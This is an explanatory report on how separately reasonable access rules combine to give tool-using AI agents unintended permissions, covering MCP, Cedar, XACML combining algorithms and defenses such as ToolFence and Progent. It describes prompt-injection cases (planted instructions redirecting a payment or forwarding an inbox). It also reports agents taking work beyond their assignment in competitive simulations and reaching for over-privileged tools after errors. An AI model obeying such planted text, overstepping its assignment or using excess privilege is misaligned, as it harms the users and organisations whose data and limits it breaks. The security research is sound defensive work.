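# Unintended permissions from combined policies for tool-using AI agents

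## How rules that are each reasonable can together permit something unwanted

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by repeatedly calling other software. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a file. The agent searches the mailbox, retrieves messages and writes to the disk. Because these steps have real effects, whoever runs the agent needs rules about which steps it may take. In an organization of any size, several people write those rules, each for a different purpose, and software combines them to allow or deny each step. The combined rules can permit actions that none of those people intended.

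A tool is software that an agent can use. A tool call is one action that the agent asks a tool to perform, such as sending an email, with arguments that specify the address and text. *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model only produces structured text naming a tool and its arguments. An ordinary, deterministic program reads that text, makes the call and adds the result to the model's input, and then the model runs again. Rules can take effect after the model proposes a call and before the program makes it.

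Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting language-model applications to outside data and tools. Anthropic introduced it in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An MCP server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments, and the application around the model sends calls to the server. The current specification (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can discover and call them based on its own reading of the situation. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

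To apply a rule to a tool call, software first turns the call into a request. Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon developed for writing access rules, gives a request four parts: the principal (who is acting), the action, the resource it acts on, and the context, which holds any further facts about the occasion. A rule is a single statement that permits or forbids every request meeting its conditions. A policy is a set of rules together with the method for turning them into one decision. (The usage varies: in its own glossary Cedar calls each single rule a "policy".)

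Under default deny, a system refuses any request that no rule permits. Cedar follows this convention, as does Amazon's commercial agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, according to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*. Default deny makes omissions easier to notice, because a missing permission stops work and people complain. In a system that allows everything by default, a missing prohibition can go unnoticed for years. But default deny does not stop an unwanted request that some rule permits.

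The other standard precaution is least privilege. NIST, the US standards institute, defines it in its glossary as limiting the access of users, and of processes acting for them, to the minimum they need for their assigned tasks.

### The salary report

Suppose a company's office assistant is an agent with five tools: read_file, search_web, summarize, send_email and delete_record. The personnel department permits it to read salary files for internal reports. The communications department permits it to email reports to a list of outside subscribers. General rules permit it to search the web and summarize whatever it finds. Everything else is denied by default.

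A manager now asks the assistant to write a short report comparing the company's pay with the rest of the industry's and send it to the usual list. The assistant makes four tool calls.

| Call | Rule that permits it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| read_file on the salary spreadsheet | Personnel: salary files, for internal reports | The assistant holds every employee's pay |
| search_web for industry pay figures | General permission to search | It also holds public figures |
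| summarize on both | General permission to summarize | A two-page report with average pay by department |
| send_email to the outside list, report attached | Communications: reports to the outside list | The subscribers hold the company's salary figures |

In a department with one employee, the average is that employee's salary.

The words "for internal reports" in the personnel rule did not help. The assistant was preparing a report when it opened the spreadsheet, and nothing in that request showed where the report would end up. When it sent the email, the recipient and the type of attachment were both approved, but nothing in the request recorded that the attachment came partly from a salary file. Personnel had assumed that reports made from its files stay in the building, while Communications had assumed that anything called a report is fit for outsiders to read. Each assumption was sensible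 within its own department, but they could not both hold for the same report, and no one was in a position to notice the conflict.

In *ChainCaps*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry benchmarks, summarizes the two together and emails the result to a distribution list. Each call is individually authorized. They stress that this can happen in ordinary work, without an attack.

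### What counts as an unintended permission

An unintended permission is a request, or a sequence of requests, that the combined rules allow although no author of the rules meant to allow it. Written out for a sequence *q*₁, …, *q*ₙ, the definition has two conditions:

1. The policy allows each *q*ᵢ at the moment the agent makes it.
2. No author of any rule in the policy meant to allow the sequence as a whole.

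Personnel meant to allow the reading of the spreadsheet and communications meant to allow the email, but neither meant to allow the whole chain. People who write rules have kinds of action in mind, seldom individual tool calls. Whoever permitted web searches never pictured the query about industry pay, but still meant to allow it because it is the sort of search the rule was for. A permission can also be unintended without causing harm. Even if the spreadsheet had been blank, the rules would have left the same path open from salary files to outside subscribers.

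A program can check the first condition, but the second concerns what people intended, which may not be written down anywhere. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, avoid this problem by defining a closely related concept, the compositional authorization failure. This is either a run that violates a global policy even though every action passes its own check, or a pair of runs whose actions all pass their checks but which violate the policy only when compared. The global policy represents what the user authorized for the episode, which makes it possible to prove theorems about violations. Someone has to write that policy first, and Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that specifying its clause about purpose can take substantial human judgment.

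*Paradigm Regained*, a 2003 security paper by Miller and Shapiro, distinguishes permission from authority. Permission covers what a program may do directly to the objects it can reach. Authority also includes the effects it can cause through permitted interactions with other programs. In the paper's example, Bob has no permission to read a password file, but Alice does, and she may talk to Bob. If she sends him copies, Bob has authority to read the file without permission. The outside subscribers likewise have authority to read the salaries without permission.

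Miller and Shapiro also point out that "least privilege" could mean least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The office example largely satisfies least permission, since each department granted about what its own work required. But it badly violates least authority, because the two grants together let the assistant publish the payroll. Someone would have to look at both grants together to see this.

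### Three faults that look similar

Some rules are too broad by themselves. Microsoft's security guidance from July 2026 describes a team that gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because this is quick and the job looks read-only. When the agent later has to fix what it finds, the team grants something wider than intended. Such a rule permits the unwanted request however it is read, even if every other rule is deleted, so the rule itself has to be narrowed. In the office example, the unwanted result depends on both rules. Without the personnel rule, default deny would stop the assistant from opening the spreadsheet, and without the communications rule, the assistant couldn't send the report.

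Sources disagree about how narrow a grant can be in practice. Microsoft recommends roles built around small tasks, with extra access that lasts only as long as a particular workflow. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (Kanchi, 2026) argues that no organization reissues its access rules for every ticket, and that least privilege for each task is not achievable at scale. Even if narrow roles were practical, they would not fully solve the problem. Microsoft's guidance warns that the real risk often emerges when several "reasonable" roles combine into a high-impact chain of actions.

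An agent can also break a rule or go beyond its assignment. Kanchi ran pairs of agents in simulated workplaces where the access controls let each agent act on both agents' work, but written instructions assigned each only its own. When the agents competed, and their options listed an action against the other agent's work along with what it would gain them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took work outside its assignment in 52 of 52 episodes. No agent did so when the action was missing from the list, although the tool for it was always available. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, had the same incentive and stayed within their assignments in all 100 episodes. The simulations were built to make overstepping profitable, so these rates don't indicate how often it would happen in ordinary offices. They do show that this fault depends on the model and on how software presents its options.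 A better-behaved model helps much less with an unintended permission, because the agent has no rule to break, as with the office assistant, which did what the manager asked and followed every rule it had.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides malicious instructions in data the agent will read. A web page that the assistant finds while looking for pay figures might contain a line telling it to attach the whole spreadsheet to its next email. Such an attack may well use a sequence of actions that the rules already permitted. That kind of sequence can also cause a leak without an attacker. Adam and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to set up a new project by copying a configuration file from an old one, and then to publish the project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The file contains a private key, the copying and the publishing are separate calls, and the key ends up in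 public. They observed this with the model Claude 4.5 Haiku but don't report how often it happens. The model's attention was the only safeguard, though a more careful model might have spotted the key.

### Five ways combination goes wrong

Unintended permissions arise through several mechanisms, and a design that stops one may not stop the others. The office assistant can serve as an example of each.

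1. Several rules match one request. Personnel permits delete_record on job applications more than two years old, the legal department forbids deleting anything a lawsuit may need, and for an old application in a live lawsuit the software lets the permission win.
2. Software reads a grant containing "or" too widely. A manager writes that the assistant may email the summary or the full report, meaning whichever of them the lawyers clear, and the software permits both.
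3. The agent uses up a grant in the wrong order. A manager allows one email to the outside list, intending it for a press release; the assistant sends the pay comparison first, which counts as the one email, and the press release stays behind.
4. Permitted calls form a forbidden sequence. The salary report is such a case, and Jiang and colleagues call the pattern permission laundering.
5. The agent pools the authority of several parties. An employee who may not open salary files asks the assistant, which may, what a colleague earns (security researchers call an intermediary in this position a confused deputy).

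"Combination" here covers more than two departments' rules meeting in one system. The grant with "or" in it combines two options in one sentence, and the single-email grant fails because of the order of the calls. Real incidents will often belong under more than one heading. For example, the employee's question about a colleague's pay also involves a sequence, a read and then a reply.

### Why agents make it worse

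The problem is decades older than language models. The glossary of Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines "confinement" as allowing a borrowed program to have access to data while ensuring that it cannot release the information. At that time, people could usually count on a program staying the same from one day to the next.

Christodorescu and colleagues compare an agent with a phone app. A developer builds the app for a fixed set of tasks and picks its permissions from a list, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the app needs them. An agent has no such code to read, because it in effect composes a new program for every task. The permissions it needs also change with the task. An agent told to comment on issue 745 in a project tracker needs write access to one comment box. If it is then told to summarize the same issue, it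 no longer needs that access.

No one reviews the order of the calls beforehand either. The model chooses it as it works, and Jiang and colleagues note that it depends on the wording of the prompt, retrieved text, partial outputs and tool results, so the unsafe flow often comes to light only when the workflow runs. Five tools allow 5⁴ = 625 different sequences of four calls, even ignoring the arguments. A sixth tool raises this to 1,296, but a reviewer who approves tools one at a time considers only the six tools. Adam and colleagues conclude that fixed, global rules cannot prevent leaks like the one with the private key, except through blanket restrictions, such as cutting off the network, which users would quickly disable. This conclusion rests on argument, not measurement, and some of the designs meant to prevent such leaks test it.

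The speed of agents also weakens human review. Microsoft observes that an agent chains actions across systems without a human explicitly approving each step. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, but the protocol itself cannot enforce this. Where applications do ask for approval, Adam and colleagues point to alert fatigue, in which people stop reading the prompts. A prompt also typically covers only one call. For the fourth call in the office example, it would show a report being sent to an approved list, which is the only information available to the communications rule. A person who opens the attachment may notice the salaries, but probably will not open it on the fortieth prompt of the day.

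## Where an agent's tool calls are checked and what the rules can refer to

The office assistant's last call, the email to the outside list, begins as a few lines of structured text naming send_email, a recipient and an attachment. The program around the model intercepts this text before the email is sent. It then builds a request in which the assistant is the principal, sending is the action, the list is the resource, and the context might include the name of the manager who set the task. A policy engine checks the request against the rules. If the engine allows the call, the program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. If the engine denies it, the tool doesn't run, and the model usually gets an error message.

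*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes how Pi, an open-source toolkit for coding agents, intercepts tool calls. Before Pi carries out a call, it notifies any add-on registered to check calls. If an add-on returns "block", Pi drops the call and sends the reason to the model. The wording of the refusal affects what the agent does next. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), the software responds to a blocked call by telling the agent to try other tools or arguments and continue with the user's task. This saves a lot of legitimate work, but it also prompts the agent to look for another route that the rules happen to permit.

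### Why the check sits outside the model

A reference monitor is a component that checks every attempted access. It is meant to be impossible to bypass, safe from tampering by the programs it controls, and small enough for people to verify. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "complete mediation" for checking every access.

An instruction in the prompt, such as "never email salary data outside the company", does not meet this standard. The model reads it with the rest of its input, which may include web pages written by an attacker, and may not follow it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that a monitor that correctly denies access 99% of the time still leaves 1% to exploit. If its errors are independent, someone who tries 100 times gets through at least once with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker can raise that probability by searching for inputs that fool the model.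 An ordinary program applying a written rule gives the same answer to the same request every time, and if the rule is wrong, someone can read it and fix it.

Many agents run tool calls without checking them first. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, three common toolkits for building agents. All three let a developer choose which tools an agent gets, but by default none of them checks each call's actual arguments before running it.

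Where a check runs also limits which actions it can control. Progent can run as a proxy between an agent and its MCP servers, which requires no change to the agent's code, but Shi and colleagues note that it then misses any tools built into the agent. When an agent operates a web browser, its tool calls are clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about keystrokes makes little sense. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a system called ceLLMate that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, since these show what a click does.

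### What a rule mentions and what it leaves open

Rules can apply at several levels, from the list of tools the model sees to the data that comes back.

| Level | Example for the office assistant | What the agent still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Visible tools | The model sees send_email but not delete_record | Whether and how to use the tools it sees |
| Callable tools | The assistant may call send_email when preparing reports | Recipient, text and attachment |
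| Arguments | It may send only to the outside list | Text and attachment |
| Returned data | read_file leaves out the names in salary files | What to do with the remaining data |

The OAuth standard lets a user authorize one service to act on an account at another without sharing a password. Its permissions are called scopes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers a kind of operation, such as initiating a bank transfer, but not the particulars that a task implies, such as the payee. The bank's server therefore treats every transfer under the scope as equally authorized.

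*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives an example involving a tool called send_money, which takes a recipient and an amount. A user asks an agent to pay $100 to the recipient named in a bill, so the rules have to permit send_money. A message planted by an attacker then tells the agent to pay the same $100 into a different account. The tool and the amount match the user's request, and no rule mentions the recipient, so the payment goes through. The rule's author unintentionally let the agent pay anyone by permitting the tool without restricting the recipient.

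Before the agent starts work, ToolFence has a separate model read the user's request and trusted tool descriptions and write a list of capabilities. Each capability names a tool, its effect, how often the agent may use it, and a constraint on each argument. A sensitive argument must have the exact value found in the request or in a trusted record. A derived argument must match the output of a particular earlier call, such as one that reads a bill. The agent may choose other arguments freely. An ordinary program then checks every call for a matching capability, correct values and remaining uses. Data from tools can supply a derived value but cannot create a capability. When a call has no matching capability, another isolated model reviews it and may add one.

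Li and colleagues tested ToolFence on four benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates banking, travel, messaging and office work, with malicious instructions planted in the data. Their tests on ASB combine planted instructions with poisoned agent memories, AgentLAB spreads an attack over many steps, and MCPTox hides it in tool descriptions. With Qwen3-max as the agent's model, the results were:

| Benchmark | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, ToolFence | Tasks completed without attacks, undefended | Tasks completed without attacks, ToolFence |
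|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 21.2% | 0.0% | 66.3% | 64.3% |
| ASB | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| AgentLAB | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4% | 61.1% |
| MCPTox | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2% | 65.4% |

The checks on arguments block many attacks. When Li and colleagues removed them in a test on ASB with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the ability to add capabilities during a task barely affected security, but it lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, below the 40.1% completed with no defense. On a subset of AgentDojo, ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as the undefended agent, while CaMeL, an earlier system that tracks data through the agent's work, took 12.95 times as long.

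A further experiment used 285 unauthorized calls. Permission by tool name alone let through 254 of them. Requiring each value to come from the right source reduced this to 231, also checking the stage of the task reduced it to 118, and adding a limit on the number of uses reduced it to 5. Li and colleagues had added wrong-stage and repeat-use cases to test these last two checks, so the two large drops are weak evidence of how common such cases are. The five remaining calls all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord, so the value came from exactly the source the rule required.

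### Permissions on resources instead of tools

A limit on the recipients of send_email does not restrict a second tool that can also send messages. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) therefore attaches permissions to resources. For example, a user might grant an agent "read" permission on the calendar for June 2026, and that permission applies whichever tool the agent uses.

To check a call, AC4A needs two functions from the calendar application. One takes the call, with its actual arguments, and returns the permissions it requires. The other compares a required permission with a granted one and returns whatever the grant does not cover. AC4A subtracts the user's grants one by one from the required permissions and allows the call only if nothing remains. If the agent tries to read the calendar from June 1 to July 15 with a grant for June, the first half of July remains and AC4A refuses the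 call. The user can also see from the remainder which permission is missing.

AC4A applies the same grants to agents that use web pages. It hides protected parts of a page before the agent sees them, so here the rule limits the data the agent receives. But any part of the page that nobody has mapped to a resource stays visible, so the default is to allow access rather than deny it. AC4A also relies on the application to report correctly what each call needs. If the calendar reports that a call needs only January when it also reads into mid-February, AC4A checks only for permission to read January.

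Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with a game and a flight booking that involves Outlook, Expedia and a payment wallet. An agent allowed to read the June calendar could not read July or create an event on June 29. It could not book a flight until the user granted permission for that flight, and even then it could not read the credit card. The demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but they include no rates of attack success or task completion, so they don't show how well it would work for users. Two of AC4A's limits matter for unintended permissions. It cannot yet express a rule such as "check out, but only below $200", and its permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent allowed to change one event on a certain day can later delete another event on that day.

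In *MiniScope*, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) compute a small set of scopes from the OAuth scopes that services already offer. They argue that hand-written policies require security expertise, and that relying on a language model to confine an agent gives no rigorous guarantee. MiniScope chooses scopes based on which ones contain others. For example, permission to manage a mailbox includes permission to read it. Where containment does not settle the choice, an optimization program picks the set with the lowest total weight.

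*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) observes that Zhu and colleagues do not discuss whether the lowest-cost set of permissions is unique. Suppose an agent needs a contract that is both attached to an email and stored in a shared folder. Permission to read all mail would be enough, and so would permission to read the whole folder, but neither permission contains the other. Which one is "least" then depends on the costs someone assigned to mail and files.

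### Policies written for a single task

Shi and colleagues argue that a policy broad enough for every task won't stop attacks, and that a policy written for one task is too narrow for others. Their system, Progent, therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. The rules take the form "allow send_email when the recipient is Alice" or "forbid send_email when the recipient is outside the company". If both kinds of rule match a call, Progent follows the one that forbids it, which is one of several ways to resolve such conflicts. It also blocks any call that no rule matches.

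Often the request alone does not determine which permissions a task needs. In Progent's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the policy has to permit more actions. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the policy can be narrowed to allow messages only to that account. But one of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and the model that updates the policy may follow it and permit the forwarding.

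Progent handles this by comparing the old and new policies. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. An update to *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*),

meaning that the new policy allows nothing the old one did not. A solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of logical conditions, looks for a call that would violate this. If one exists, the update needs approval, even if it also removes other permissions. The planted email can thus fool the model that writes the policy, but it cannot broaden the policy unnoticed.

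With GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, 39.9% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. Task completion stayed about the same on both benchmarks. Shi and colleagues automatically approved every broadening of the policy in these tests, to imitate a careless user, so the figures measure how well a language model writes policies without the solver's veto. The initial policy, without updates, cut attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Rejecting every broadening gave the best security of any fully automatic setting. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent for depending on a language model to filter out malicious instructions, and that criticism still holds when approval is automatic.

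Organizations, developers and users can also add fixed policies to Progent, ranked by priority. Progent applies a lower-ranked policy only when the higher-ranked one neither allows nor forbids a call. The policy for a task therefore cannot override a fixed prohibition or narrow a fixed permission. The combination can still allow more than the fixed policy does, although Shi and colleagues state that it never does. For example, if the fixed policy has no rule about send_email, the decision passes to the task's policy, which may allow the call. In the AgentDojo tests, the fixed policy allowed common read-only tools for every task, so those tools stayed available even when a task did not need them.

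A policy derived from a request can be too generous if the request is vague and the model has to guess, or if the request contains a false premise, as with the landlord's account number. Adding to the policy later is also risky. Li and colleagues found that attackers could spread instructions over several records until a malicious step looked like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewing model sometimes approved overly broad permissions as a result. The coding-agent system in *Authority Is Not a String* sets an upper limit on permissions before the agent has read any files or tool output. This keeps attackers' text out of the decision, but it means the limit is based on a prediction about unread files.

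A user may also request something that someone else wanted to prevent. Progent does not defend against attacks that stay within what the user's task requires, and the salary report example involves no attack. A policy written from the manager's request would probably allow both the salary file and the outside list.

### When the agent chooses among permitted tools

When the rules allow several tools, the result depends on the model's habits. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 544 simulated tasks with six tools each. Every tool could complete the task on its own, but three had more privilege than necessary, such as administrator rights or access to far more data. The simulation also made the lower-privilege tools fail temporarily, for example with connection errors. Yang and colleagues counted a case as over-privileged if the model used a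 higher-privilege tool within five turns while it still had a lower-privilege one to try.

Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and 55.9% for Llama 3.1 8B, two small models, but below 10% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. Failures made a large difference. GPT-5.2 started with a higher-privilege tool in only 5 cases, but moved to one in 13 cases after trying one lower-privilege tool and in 35 after trying two. Some of this looks forgivable, since a person might also give up on a third tool after two had failed, but the models moved to a more powerful tool after errors that had nothing to do with privilege. The simulation may also exaggerate how often agents face such a choice.

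Training a model to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool use. One such method cut Qwen2.5-7B's score on a test of harmful behavior from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its over-privileged tool use rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Prompt instructions to prefer low privilege helped, but less so once tools began to fail. Training aimed specifically at over-privileged tool use worked better, though Qwen3-8B still used over-privileged tools in 27.0% of cases afterward. Since every tool in these tests was authorized, a reference monitor would have allowed all of these calls. Preventing them requires withholding the more powerful tools until the task needs them.

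### Asking the user

The best reason to ask the user is that they often know better than anyone what a task requires. When a person reviewed Progent's initial policy and every proposed broadening, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Such review need not interrupt the user constantly, because only 6% of the policy updates were broadenings.

One argument against asking users for permission often is that they answer badly. Wu, Yang and colleagues, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data, five of which included data the task did not need. Despite a warning to watch for this, no participant decided correctly on every item, and only 18.7% did so on at least 90% of the items. Participants shared an item about 78% of the time when they wrongly believed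 the task needed it, and refused 62.5% of the time when they correctly saw that it did not. More prompts are unlikely to improve this. Li and colleagues note that users accept the vast majority of permission prompts, which weakens the scrutiny the prompts are meant to provide.

Wu and colleagues suggest predicting the answers instead. Their system gives a language model a user's past decisions, along with predictions based on similar users, and has it predict what the user would decide. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it would have granted 15.2% of the requests that users refused. Restricting it to confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4%, but then it covered only 25.9% of requests and left the rest to the user. Without past decisions, accuracy was 66.9%. Better accuracy would not prevent oversharing, because the system learns what people choose to share, and people share too much.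 Participants unnecessarily shared the name of their workspace in 88.9% of instances.

AC4A lets users decide how much to delegate. When a permission is missing, the agent can ask for it, look for a way around it, or have a language model draft it for the user to confirm. In YOLO mode, the model grants the permission itself, which Sharma and Grossman describe as offering no security beyond a log.

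The content of a prompt matters as much as its frequency. A prompt for the assistant's email would show only that call. If the manager instead reviewed a policy for the whole task before it began, the manager would see the salary file and the outside list on the same screen.

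## How several matching rules are turned into one decision

A manager tells the office assistant to clear out old job applications. One of them, from 2023, belongs to a candidate who is now suing the company, so the call to delete_record matches both a personnel rule that permits it and a legal rule that prohibits it. The program has to either run the call or refuse it. The method for turning several matching rules into one decision is called a combining algorithm. The person who chooses the algorithm may be someone who wrote neither rule.

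OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017) defines a standard set of these algorithms. XACML is a language for writing access rules. OASIS, an industry standards body, designed it with large organizations in mind, where personnel, legal and finance may each manage part of the policy. Rules are grouped into policies, and policies into policy sets. Each policy specifies the algorithm that combines its rules, and each policy set specifies one that combines its policies.

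### Permit, deny, not applicable, indeterminate

An XACML rule has an effect, either permit or deny, and conditions that determine which requests it covers. The rule returns its effect if a request meets the conditions and "not applicable" if it doesn't. It returns "indeterminate" if an error prevents the engine from checking the conditions, for example when the register of lawsuits is offline. Policies and policy sets return the same four outcomes.

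A permit or deny decision settles whether the call goes ahead. For the other two outcomes, that depends on the program that guards the tool, and OASIS defines three versions of this program. A deny-biased guard refuses the call, a permit-biased guard allows it, and the standard leaves the base version's behavior undefined. In a later, nonbinding section, OASIS tells implementers that a guard must refuse anything without an explicit permit, which contradicts its definition of the permit-biased guard. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson argue that using English paragraphs in a standard leads to misinterpretation, so they wrote a formal semantics for XACML 3.0.

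According to OASIS, many web servers treat "not applicable" as permission, so they may allow a request that a prohibition accidentally fails to match. OASIS recommends a catch-all deny policy that turns "not applicable" into a refusal. Suppose the office assistant has a deny-biased guard, which allows a call only if it is explicitly permitted.

### Four combining algorithms

Deny-overrides returns deny if any rule returns deny. If none does and no rule failed to evaluate, it returns permit as long as at least one rule returns permit. Permit-overrides returns permit if any rule returns permit, no matter how many return deny. First-applicable checks the rules in their listed order and returns the effect of the first one that applies. Only-one-applicable combines whole policies that are meant not to overlap. If exactly one policy covers the request, it returns that policy's result, and if two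 or more do, it returns indeterminate.

Suppose three rules govern deletions, listed in this order:

1. Personnel permits deleting job applications more than two years old.
2. Legal forbids deleting any record that a live lawsuit may need.
3. The IT department permits deleting anything in the archive folder.

| Record to delete | Matching rules | Deny-overrides | Permit-overrides | First-applicable | Only-one-applicable |
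|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old application, no lawsuit | 1 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Old application, live lawsuit | 1, 2 | Deny | Permit (unwanted) | Permit (unwanted) | Indeterminate |
| Archived invoice, live lawsuit | 2, 3 | Deny | Permit (unwanted) | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Old archived application, no lawsuit | 1, 3 | Permit | Permit | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Recent application, no lawsuit | None | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

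Permit-overrides lets the assistant delete both records that legal wanted to keep. First-applicable protects the invoice but not the application, only because legal's rule comes after personnel's and before IT's. Moving legal's rule to the top would make first-applicable give the same five answers as deny-overrides.

In this example, only-one-applicable never permits anything against the legal department's wishes. But it blocks the deletion of the old archived application, which two departments permit and nobody forbids. It checks only which policies cover a request, so each of the three rules needs its own policy. In a 2024 draft of XACML 4.0, OASIS removed this algorithm and merged policies and policy sets into one construct. Version 4.0 was still a draft in February 2026, when OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 4.0* (2026) made it the XML form of a more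 general model, defined in OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026).

### Algorithms inside algorithms

Policy sets can use a different algorithm at each level, and a prohibition overridden at a lower level has no effect at the top. Suppose the records office puts personnel's and legal's rules into one policy with permit-overrides. IT's rule has its own policy, and head office combines the two policies with deny-overrides, believing that any denial will win. For the application in the lawsuit, the records office's policy returns permit and IT's returns not applicable. No denial reaches the top level, so the final result is permit. Legal's rule would have blocked the deletion if head office had placed it directly in the outer set.

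XACML has two other algorithms that never return "not applicable" or "indeterminate". Deny-unless-permit returns permit if any rule permits and deny otherwise. Permit-unless-deny returns deny if any rule denies and permit otherwise. OASIS describes both as particularly useful at the top level, where the guard needs a definite answer. At a lower level, they return deny or permit even when no rule applies, and that result is then combined with the results of other policies.

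Suppose legal keeps its one prohibition in a policy that covers all deletions, and chooses permit-unless-deny, meaning only that it has no objection to other deletions. The assistant then asks to delete an application that arrived last month. Personnel's and IT's policies return not applicable, but legal's returns permit. Even with deny-overrides at the top, the result is permit because no policy returned deny. Legal's policy, whose only rule is a prohibition, therefore authorizes the deletion of nearly every record in the company.

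The reverse mistake blocks legitimate work. If personnel uses deny-unless-permit in a policy covering all deletions, that policy denies every deletion except that of old applications. With deny-overrides at the top, IT can then no longer delete invoices from the archive.

### Cedar's single rule

Cedar applies the same rule to every request and offers no choice of algorithms. The engine allows a request if at least one permit policy matches and no forbid policy does (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, *Cedar*, 2024). In the paper's example, a to-do application permits every user to create lists but forbids interns from doing so. An intern's request matches both policies, so the engine denies it.

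Let *P* be the set of requests that at least one permit matches, and *F* the set that at least one forbid matches. If every rule evaluates without error, the set of allowed requests is

*A* = *P* \ *F*,

that is, everything in *P* that is not also in *F*. The order of the rules makes no difference, because *P* and *F* contain the same requests whichever rule the engine considers first. Cutler and colleagues modeled Cedar in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and used it to prove that Cedar denies by default and that order does not affect its decisions.

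Under this formula, adding a permit can enlarge *P* and deleting a forbid can shrink *F*, so either change may widen what the agent can do but never narrow it. Adding a forbid or deleting a permit may narrow it but never widen it. A reviewer can therefore quickly see the direction of a change, although not its size.

Permits from separate authors add up. If personnel permits deleting applications only after two years, and IT permits deleting anything in the archive folder, the assistant may delete a two-week-old application that someone has archived, because the two-year condition limits only personnel's own permit. To protect recent applications from everyone, personnel has to write a forbid rule, which requires foreseeing that someone else might permit their deletion.

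Under deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable, adding a permit never narrows access and adding a deny never widens it, as long as the new rule evaluates without error. Under first-applicable, moving a rule can also widen access. Only-one-applicable differs because adding a second permit can cancel the first, as with the old archived application.

### Permissions that grow without a new permit

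A prohibition can also stop covering people it was meant to cover. OASIS describes an engineering department where everyone except secretaries may change source code. The department merges with another whose "administrative assistants" do the same work as secretaries. Nobody updates the rule, so the assistants can change the code. OASIS notes that this is easy to avoid when one person administers all the policies, but that explicit safeguards are needed when several people do.

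New kinds of resources can have a similar effect. The data company Redpanda uses Cedar in its platform for running agents. Its *Manage Access Policies* (2026) describes groups of actions such as "get", which includes reading agents, budgets and transcripts. A permit for the whole group also covers any new type of resource that later supports "get". Redpanda therefore refuses to save such a permit unless it names a resource type. It accepts forbids without one, because it is safer for a prohibition to grow than for a permission to.

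Redpanda's templates carry a related risk. A template defines a set of actions, and many policies can link to it. Editing the template changes every linked policy at once, so someone who adds an action for one team may also grant it to others. Redpanda advises checking who uses a template before adding actions to it.

### Cedar as a service for agents

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore applies the same decision rule to tool calls. As AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains, a developer stores rules in a policy engine and attaches the engine to a gateway between the agent and its tools. AgentCore checks each call that passes through the gateway and logs the decision. The check runs outside the agent's code.

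According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, developers can write the rules in Cedar or in Dogwood, an open-source language that accepts every valid Cedar policy and adds other kinds of condition. Some of these conditions depend on what happened earlier in the session. Others use a score that a guardrail computes for the call, such as an estimate of whether it involves a prompt attack. AgentCore combines all the rules under the same permit and forbid model, but a rule based on a guardrail score is only as reliable as the score.

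### When a rule fails to evaluate

Legal's prohibition works only if the engine can check whether a lawsuit needs the record. Suppose the register is offline, so it can't. In XACML, legal's rule returns "Indeterminate{D}", where D means that the answer could have been deny but not permit. Personnel's rule returns permit. Deny-overrides combines the two into "Indeterminate{DP}", since the correct answer could be either, and the deny-biased guard refuses the call. Under permit-overrides, the result is permit despite the error.

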